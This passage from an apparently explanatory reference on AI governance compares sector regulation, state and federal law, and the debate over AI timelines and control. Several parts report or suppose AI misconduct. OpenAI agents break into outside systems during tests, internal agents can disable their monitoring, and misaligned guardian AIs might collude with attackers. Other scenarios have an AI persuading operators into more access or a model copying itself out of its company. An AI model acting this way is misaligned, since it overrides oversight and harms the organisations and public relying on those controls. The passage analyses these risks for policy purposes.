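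A government can make this comparison only if one office receives both kinds of report. California's Office of Emergency Services already accepts both, since SB 53 lets developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents to it, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley Austin. But the law's definition of these incidents excluded the best-known AI incident of the year, so the office may have received almost no reports of either kind.

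## Can existing sector regulators govern AI?

A hospital, bank or airline that has an accident with AI usually already answers to a regulator, regardless of new AI laws. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that most high-risk industries face strict rules that apply with or without AI, and they want governments to build on those rules. They think regulators are right to focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

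### Why spread the work among several agencies?

An agency that has overseen an industry for decades knows what tends to go wrong there, and it can act without a new definition of AI. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. The rule applies whether a person or a program is selling. Aviation regulators have also held AI to the industry's existing safety standards.

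Sector regulators can also adjust their standards to the context. A chatbot that makes up one fact in a hundred may be good enough to draft advertisements but not to recommend drug doses.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer polycentric governance, in which regulators' authority overlaps, to a single AI agency. If one regulator is slow, mistaken or under an industry's influence, another can still act. The benefit is visible in American employment law. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. Older job applicants could still pursue a lawsuit accusing the software company Workday of screening them out with AI, because they had brought the case themselves. States also kept their own powers, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that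 discriminate.

Overlap also has costs. Companies may face contradictory rules, and each agency may assume that another one is watching.

### Medical devices: what a developer must show

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness and patient records from that definition. Congress also excluded some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. These limits matter because flawed tools can reach hospitals without FDA clearance, as Epic's sepsis tool did.

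The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far are in the moderate-risk class, and their makers usually need to show only that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Makers of high-risk devices must produce clinical evidence. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

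Under the equivalence test, the FDA can clear a program because it matches an older one, which the FDA cleared because it matched a still older one, even if nobody ever tested whether any of them helped patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism. Even studies of accuracy are often missing. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them.

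### Medical devices: updates, monitoring and recalls

The FDA's system assumes that a device will stay much the same after approval, but AI developers expect to keep changing theirs. A *predetermined change control plan* is meant to solve this problem by having the manufacturer describe future changes and how it will test them. For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and set the accuracy the retrained program must reach. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release the update without another application. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), final guidance from August 2025 also covers what the manufacturer must tell users and which changes still need a new submission.

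After the FDA approves an AI medical device, the manufacturer must report adverse events and address security flaws. It is unsettled whether the FDA also has enough authority to monitor how well these devices perform in ordinary use, and Congress has ordered the agency to assess whether it needs more.

A recall of an AI-enabled medical device may involve correcting its software rather than removing the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, covers 950 devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorization, MedTech Dive reports. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

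Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. They estimate that missing information about clinical studies raised the recall rate by 39 percent, but the plausible range runs from a 16 percent reduction to more than a tripling. This study alone therefore does not establish that untested devices are more dangerous.

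A recall rate of about 5 percent could mean that most devices work, or that few hospitals check them closely enough to notice mistakes. The early recalls show that the system catches some errors soon after patients encounter them, but catching them beforehand would be more reassuring.

### A harder test: generative AI in medicine

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Testers cannot try every question a patient might ask, and the same question may get different answers. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices, which received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

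Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. A device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then confirm that it works under realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect treatment.

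Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and it fits the resilience approach. But the agency should settle its monitoring powers first. Otherwise, patients would bear the added uncertainty without the closer monitoring meant to protect them.

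Many people ask a general-purpose chatbot about their health instead of using a medical device. The FDA's authority depends largely on a product's intended use, so a company that does not market its chatbot for diagnosis may fall outside the rules even if millions of people use it for that. California closed a small part of this gap in January 2026, when its medical licensing boards gained the power to act against AI products that pose as licensed professionals.

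### Driverless cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects and can order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, the motor vehicle department issues permits for testing and deployment, and the utilities commission regulates paid rides. To deploy driverless cars there, a company must certify that they can obey traffic laws and that it has tested them, and show that it can pay for damage they might cause. Companies can send out routine software updates without federal approval, but since 2021 they have had to report certain crashes to the federal agency.

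California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. A car driven by a person had thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the lost permits were a big reason Cruise fell behind Waymo, which they describe as more cautious. They see driverless cars as evidence that light regulation by several agencies can give safer companies a commercial advantage. That is plausible, but they compare only four companies, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company, Alphabet.

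Waymo's record shows how software updates complicate enforcement. An update can reach every car overnight, but someone still has to check that it worked. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could drive into gates and chains, though it had installed the fix months earlier. In December it recalled about 3,000 cars that might pass stopped school buses. The Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo had updated the software, and in January 2026 federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry. The failed fix was noticed because several bodies were monitoring the cars.

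Driverless cars are relatively easy for sector regulators to oversee because crashes are visible and investigators can usually trace them to a vehicle. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Harm from hiring software is also hard to detect because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. Agencies overseeing this software need access to companies' records because they cannot rely on accidents to reveal problems.

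### The trouble with "high-risk" labels

Using AI to read benefit forms is much less risky than using it to decide claims, so Narayanan and Kapoor warn that calling a whole field such as benefits, insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a category error. New uses will also appear that are not on any list.

The EU's AI Act partly meets this objection. It lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk, but it exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Software that sorted incoming benefit forms could qualify, unless it profiled people. Companies assess their own systems and must document their reasons, so officials will need to check for overly optimistic assessments. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the exemption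 works.

The FDA's discussion paper rates each function by how independently the software acts and by what would happen if it were wrong. A program that displays a risk score would face lighter scrutiny than one that changes a patient's treatment by itself. This method matches scrutiny to the actual danger more closely than checking a list does, but it requires more expert judgment.

### What falls between the regulators

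A general-purpose model can be used in many sectors. If one flaw in a model causes failures in 12 products, two in each of six industries, each industry's regulator sees only two of the failures and may never learn that the other ten products failed for the same reason. Many device makers also build on other companies' models and know little about how those models work. A change control plan covers the device maker's own updates but is much less useful if the model's developer changes the model without warning.

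Sector rules also tend to apply only once someone sells or uses a product, so they would not have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and research.

Agencies need staff who understand both AI and the industry they regulate, and many have too few. Their rules can also clash. At a debate in Washington, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, complained of laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

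Britain relies on sector regulators more explicitly than most countries. Since 2023 the government has asked them to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. The principles have no legal force of their own. In 2024 a House of Commons committee thought the £10 million offered to help regulators prepare was far too little. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed an AI authority that would look for gaps between regulators and align their approaches. It would coordinate the existing agencies without replacing them, so it could fix some of the weaknesses of splitting oversight among several regulators while keeping their overlap.

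### State laws and federal attempts to override them

American states have become another set of overlapping regulators. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its assumption that state laws slow adoption.

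The federal government has tried several ways to override or discourage these laws:

- *Congress.* In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- *Lawsuits and funding.* An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones.
- *Agency policy.* In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
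- *Political pressure.* A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The replacement law relies mainly on notifying the people affected.

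The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would put federal duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it, now wants a federal floor, which would let stricter state laws survive. A floor protects people in states that want to do more, but it leaves companies with less uniform rules than they want. It also suits a fast-changing technology, since states can respond to a new danger while Congress is still debating.

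Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan's revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover work inside AI companies that no sector regulator oversees. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

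### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 also covers what happens inside developers, but it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
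4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Each layer could catch a failure in the one before. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it also creates no new regulatory requirements, so a board that ignored a bad audit would break a promise without breaking the law.

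Secrecy is also a problem for the government's own reviews of new models. That same month, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders cannot judge what a favorable review means.

### Competition rules as an ordinary tool

Some problems with AI suppliers concern competition rather than safety. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should look separately at chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He thinks governments neglect the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the market. These companies also build models and invest in other developers, and he says some have given those developers computing power ahead of rival startups.

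Ramzanali suggests three remedies from the regulation of railroads and utilities. *Interoperability* rules would make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. *Non-discrimination* rules would require a cloud company to offer competitors the same terms as its own businesses and partners. *Structural separation* would stop one company from owning both a cloud service and the businesses that depend on it.

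The railroad precedent also shows how a separation rule can leave a gap. Around 1900, railroads dominated the American coal business. In 1906 Congress barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, but three years later the Supreme Court let a railroad carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A separation rule for AI would need to cover investments as well as outright ownership. Such a rule could also cut off money that model developers need, so non-discrimination is the safer place to start.

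These rules would help a hospital switch models after a failure, and they could reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They would not make any model safer, and more competition might push developers to release models sooner.

### Which duties belong to model developers?

Sector regulators are best at handling harms that are visible, traceable to a particular product and correctable after the fact. Harms from a faulty scan reader or a car that hits gates fit this description. Biased hiring and lending fit it less well, but existing law covers them if agencies or applicants can get the evidence. Holding the model's developer responsible as well would often achieve little because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the developer cannot foresee every setting where people will use a general-purpose model.

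Only the developer can act on some other dangers, by securing unreleased weights against thieves, controlling the agents it runs internally, and testing a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has it. Governments should require these measures of the few companies that train the most capable models, since a bank or hospital regulator has no way to enforce them. Developers should also have to tell business customers about known flaws and warn them before changing a model. A medical device maker could then test the new version before it reached patients.

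## What survives if transformative AI arrives within a few years?

Most resilience measures, including new duties on model developers, take years to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is time, because they expect AI's large effects to take decades. If transformative AI arrived by about 2030, countries would have to rely on whatever measures they had finished by then.

For a government, AI arrives "faster than expected" if it outpaces the measures meant to deal with it. That could happen in three ways:

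- *Fast misuse.* AI soon gives criminals and terrorists dangerous new abilities, while the economy changes slowly.
- *Automated research.* AI does most of the work of building better AI, so decades of progress might take a few years.
- *Loss of control.* AI systems escape human control.

Fast misuse is compatible with the view of AI as normal technology, since attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganize. It has arguably begun in cybersecurity. Automated research would make both of the other cases more likely, though neither requires it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while people still directed OpenAI's research, and a more capable system might have been harder to stop.

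### How fast is AI moving?

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the longest task AI can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this length doubles roughly every four months. If the trend holds, Anthropic thinks that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks.

That forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16-hour tasks, a four-month doubling time gives 128 hours after a year, or about three working weeks, while a seven-month one gives about 52 hours. The usual test counts a task as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. A project made of ten such tasks would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts unless someone corrected the mistakes.

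AI is also doing more of the work inside AI companies. According to Huang, Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that, starting within a year or two, each leading laboratory's effective workforce, counting AI agents, will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

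Writing code is only part of research, so these figures overstate how much of it AI can do. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of all research work and does it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *p*)

Automating half the work of research doubles its speed, automating 80 percent makes it five times as fast, and automating 95 percent makes it 20 times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so a laboratory could automate its work steadily for years without much effect, then speed up abruptly. The real gains would be smaller because experiments still need chips and time to run.

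However, Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate." This is good evidence that employment will change slowly, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a hacker can benefit from AI that does only part of the work.

### Forecasts of different things

The widest disagreement is between people who expect AI to automate research soon and people who expect it to remain a tool. According to akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 more years.

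*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote it, had all moved their median forecasts for strong AGI later by November. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Strong AGI means AI that can learn, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do nearly everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. These forecasts predate the models of 2026, so they may have changed again.

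Some apparent disagreements come from different definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a forecasting website where users gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The website defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so someone could accept the forecast and still expect most people to have jobs in 2040.

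A government that sees even a one-in-ten chance of strong AGI by the early 2030s has reason to check which of its plans would be ready by then. It can do this without deciding whose forecast is right.

### Does slow adoption keep the danger away?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they study cautious institutions, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. One study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Another found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

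Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer the critique point by point, because they thought the two sides would talk past each other, but they did address adoption. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. O'Reilly gives that figure for free users and puts the share of paying users below 7 percent.

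These numbers are from 2024 and 2025, but they show why counting users can exaggerate how much work has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about the economy as a whole.

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends much less on adoption across the whole economy. The most important users of AI in it are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know how to use their own models, and few regulations stop them from doing so. If they automate research, it won't matter that hospitals are still deciding whether to use a diagnostic tool.

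Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, and that a system cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. A better model still has to pass a clinical trial. However, this reply is weak for accidents inside AI companies, because for that kind of harm, using a model internally is already deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers during the company's own tests and research, before any customer was involved.

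The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from real-world experience. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast companies could expand their tests. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less practice, and it sees no reason why AI could not learn more efficiently than humans.

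Each argument applies to some kinds of work. An AI that learns more efficiently could master driving from fewer examples, but it could not shorten a cancer trial that has to follow patients for five years. AI might therefore transform software and AI research long before it transforms medicine. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that medicine will change slowly but still be wrong about how much time governments have.

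### Can people control AI they have not aligned?

Alignment means training AI to behave as people intend. Control means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if that training fails. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's control methods come from ordinary engineering. An operator gives the system access only to what it needs, records its actions, makes important actions reversible, and installs circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. A simpler, more reliable AI can also monitor a more capable one. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

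The AI Futures Project wants these methods too, but mainly for the early years, while AI is close to human ability. It compares the later problem to facing a powerful foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an organization targeted by such a service must also worry about whether its employees are loyal. Similarly, if the AI systems guarding a network are misaligned, they might cooperate with the AI attacking it, in which case having better tools than the attacker would not help.

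Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they doubt AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They also point out that defenders can examine a system's internal workings, and they expect companies to require reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting AI with important ones.

The first reply is the most disputed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, notes that teams of people and computers once played better chess than computers alone, but argues that the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. The essay counters with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 40 percent for earlier methods. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the earlier methods were also largely computer programs and scientists use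 AlphaFold as a tool.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions could help settle the matter. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that evidence has already contradicted these predictions or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor would not count every success at persuasion against the second prediction, since persuading someone to give to charity often does them no harm. A clear failure of that prediction would be more serious than a failure of the first, because an AI that could talk its operators into giving it more access could get around many of their controls.

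Companies also do not always test AI in minor tasks first. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay describes a Microsoft chatbot that misbehaved in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected any. By October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that it had internal agents that could switch off their monitoring. Engineers may know how to build good controls, but the controls protect people only if companies use them before something goes wrong.

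### Can governments set speculative risks aside?

Narayanan and Kapoor use an asteroid to explain what they mean by a speculative risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because its probability depends on events that have not happened yet. They class catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid, because research might show that the true risk is zero.

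The AI Futures Project objects that forecasts of nuclear war are also personal judgments. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can predict with a precise model either.

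The other objection is that uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. In early March 2020, some people expected COVID-19 to spread worldwide because cases were growing exponentially. Others doubted it because most predicted disasters do not happen. Waiting for proof would have used up the time when preparation was most useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more research and better-defended infrastructure to guard against loss of control of AI. They also argue that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully planned for computers, and that people will be better able to prepare for very advanced AI once they have lived with less advanced systems.

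The asteroid comparison supports early action. Astronomers could settle whether YR4 would hit Earth because they already had telescopes and seven years before the possible impact. If research on misalignment takes five years and dangerous systems arrive in three, the answer will come too late. A government can reasonably begin with cheap precautions while it waits, but it should fund the research now and choose some precautions that do not depend on the result.

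### What both sides accept

Proponents of both views published a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely to happen within a decade because they believe strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone and would need long experience in the real world.

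This gives their view a clear test, but by the time companies had deployed strong AGI, governments would have lost much of their chance to prepare. In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept recursive self-improvement as an earlier warning sign, saying their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

The agreement on policy covers most of the agenda that both sides would need:

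- *Caution.* People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems such as weapons or data centers.
- *Openness.* Developers should explain their safety measures, admit independent auditors and report incidents. The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- *Preparation.* Governments should build technical expertise, support research on alignment, and watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.
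- *Adoption.* Spreading AI through the economy is generally good, although nobody should force it into everything as fast as possible.

The list leaves out open releases and competition among regulators, the measures Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought might make superintelligence harder to control. It also includes no plan for paying for everything or deciding what to do first. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor about 75 percent allies, but expects hard choices when protecting against catastrophe would slow economic growth.

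Some forecasts that both sides shared may already be too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. Mathematics is an easier case than most sciences because a proof needs no laboratory, but neither side expected this kind of result so soon.

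### Where adaptation runs out

Toner doubts that even a well-used adaptation buffer would be enough if several crises arrived together. One difficulty is that different threats need the same people. Suppose three dangerous capabilities appear together, each with a buffer of 18 months, and a country has one team that needs a year to prepare for each. If the team deals with them in turn, it finishes one in time, the next six months late and the last 18 months late. If it divides its time equally, it finishes all three after three years, 18 months late. A second team would help, but the country would have had to train it beforehand.

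Toner leaves AI takeover out of her argument because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons and crimes, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer would also be shorter in a loss of control, because the frontier model itself would be the danger. Defenders would gain nothing from the lag before others can get an equivalent model, and would have only the warning time before developers build the first one.

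Automated research also shortens the time available. If research became four times as fast, models would make what is now four years of progress during the year it took to write a regulation.

### Comparing policies across many futures

Planners usually predict what will happen and then choose the best policy for that prediction. Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this can fail in two ways: people who disagree about the prediction may never agree on a policy, or they may agree on one that works only if the prediction is right.

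In robust decision-making, planners start with several policies and test each one against hundreds of plausible futures. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails, then change it or combine it with another that works under those conditions. People who disagree about which future is likely can still agree on when a policy would fail.

One way to compare the results is by regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in some future than the best available policy would have done. In this invented example, the scores are the percentage of harm that each plan prevents:

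| Plan | Slow change | Fast misuse | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 90 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Controlling AI systems only | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| A mixture | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The mixture is close to the best plan in each of these futures, though it is never the best. A planner sure of slow change would choose resilience alone and would do very badly if AI escaped control.

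Keeping regret low can be unwise. Suppose the only possibilities are slow change and loss of control, and both would do equal harm. Resilience alone then prevents more harm on average unless the chance of losing control exceeds 40 percent. If loss of control would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. Comparing futures therefore still requires rough probabilities, but it shows which ones would change the decision.

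### How each measure holds up

The next table applies this approach to the resilience agenda. Its ratings are judgments made for this reference, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Fast misuse | Automated research | Loss of control | Assumption that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | About six months for first tests; two or more years for influence | High | High, with access to internal models | Medium: experts may see the danger but lack power to stop it | Developers give testers early access |
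| Incident reporting | Weeks for a voluntary channel; one to four years for a legal duty | High | Medium; high if it covers internal use | Medium for early warnings, low in a crisis | Someone notices the incident in time |
| Biological defenses | Months for screening and protective equipment; years for new medicines | High | Medium to high | Low to medium | Every DNA supplier screens its orders |
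| Cyber hardening | Hours to weeks for simple measures; years for old equipment | High | Medium | Medium | People install fixes before attackers use the flaws |
| Wide adoption | Months for a single tool; decades for the economy | Low to medium | Low | Low, or harmful if it creates dependence | There is time to learn from mistakes |
| Open models | Immediate, and nobody can reverse a release | Mixed | Uncertain | Probably harmful | Defenders benefit before attackers do |
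| Sector rules | Immediate where they exist; years for new ones | Medium | Low | Low to medium | The danger comes from a product in a regulated industry |

Government expertise holds up best, because officials need to understand AI whether or not transformative systems arrive soon. Building it is also one of the few measures that can start quickly, as Britain's AI Security Institute did. But it depends heavily on access to companies' most advanced models. If AI companies automated their research and kept those models for internal use, testers who saw only public products could be studying much weaker systems.

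The speed of AI research affects biological defenses less than cyber defenses. However quickly AI designs a pathogen, someone still has to obtain the materials and make it, so there are still DNA orders to screen.

Cyberattacks can spread without that physical delay. According to Lawfare, a program called SQL Slammer scanned more than 90 percent of the internet within ten minutes of its release and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. An emergency team could not have stopped it by calling hospitals one at a time. Measures already in place, such as disconnected controls and offline backups, matter more as attacks get faster. AI may eventually defend networks at the same speed, but Lawfare calls this speculative.

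Adoption policies hold up worst on a short timeline, even though they are central to the economic case against racing. A program that retrains workers over ten years cannot make a country safer in three. Some adoption can help sooner, such as giving hospitals AI tools to find flaws in their software. But wider adoption may also make loss of control worse. If a water company has replaced its operators with AI, officials will find it harder to order the AI shut down.

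The value of open models depends on which danger is closest. They help defenders who cannot get access to closed models, as Hugging Face found. But publishing a model that might escape control would give thousands of people the chance to run it badly. The AI Futures Project expects companies' own models to become dangerous first, so it would start by regulating those rather than banning open models while leaving companies alone.

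Sector rules fail mainly because no industry regulator oversees AI research, but they can still limit the damage. For example, a bank regulator that forbids AI systems from moving large sums without approval makes it harder for an escaped system to raise money, whichever company built it.

### Do "no-regret" measures cost nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor call three of their four groups of measures "no regret" because they would help whatever happens with AI. The label fits in the ordinary sense, since nobody would regret having a better hospital backup system. But in the stricter sense used to compare policies, a measure causes regret if the same money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

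Many resilience measures also have continuing costs. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, careful data collection and skilled analysts, early warning systems turn into occasional reviews that give no warning. Idaho National Laboratory says the value of resilience in fields such as energy, water and health care is nearly impossible to measure until an emergency, which makes resilience work easy for managers to postpone.

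People already disagree about how to divide research money. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and ask for more work on how people actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major conferences. It estimates that Microsoft alone had more than 400 researchers on bias, privacy and fairness, compared with about 125 working on alignment at all companies. The figure of 125 comes from a 2022 projection of 500 researchers worldwide and a guess that a quarter worked for companies, so it could be far off. Each side thinks the other already gets too much, so a government with a fixed research budget would have to disappoint one of them.

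Skilled people may be scarcer than money. An engineer who spends the year testing whether models can break into company networks cannot also study whether models can deceive their monitors. Cyberattacks are likely to get priority because they are already happening and ministers have to answer for them. Loss of control could then get almost no attention year after year, even if every official involved considers it important.

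Some measures, such as preparing hospitals to work without AI, serve both purposes. Better security inside AI companies makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Governments should fund measures like these first.

Another proposal, from Mengesha, is a registry of planned responses to hypothetical emergencies. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of a company but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and might find, for example, that a cloud provider intended to shut down a data center that hospitals needed. The hospitals could then arrange a backup.

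The registry would cost little compared with replacing a power grid's control systems, but companies might resist revealing their plans, and nobody has shown that it would work. It also would not make an AI system safe. Alignment research, monitoring of agents inside AI companies, and practice at shutting those agents down need their own staff and budget, because cyber hardening and disease surveillance will not produce them. A government could set aside a fixed share of its AI safety budget for this work, perhaps a fifth, and protect it from emergencies that would otherwise use it up.

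## When should governments turn from resilience to restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to be ready to change course if AI stops behaving like a normal technology, but they set no trigger for doing so. A workable trigger would need five parts: an observable signal, a body with enough access to observe it, legal authority for officials to act on it, a prepared response, and an end date, so that the restriction lapses unless someone can justify renewing it. In June 2026, the American government restricted two AI models with almost none of this in place.

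### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode

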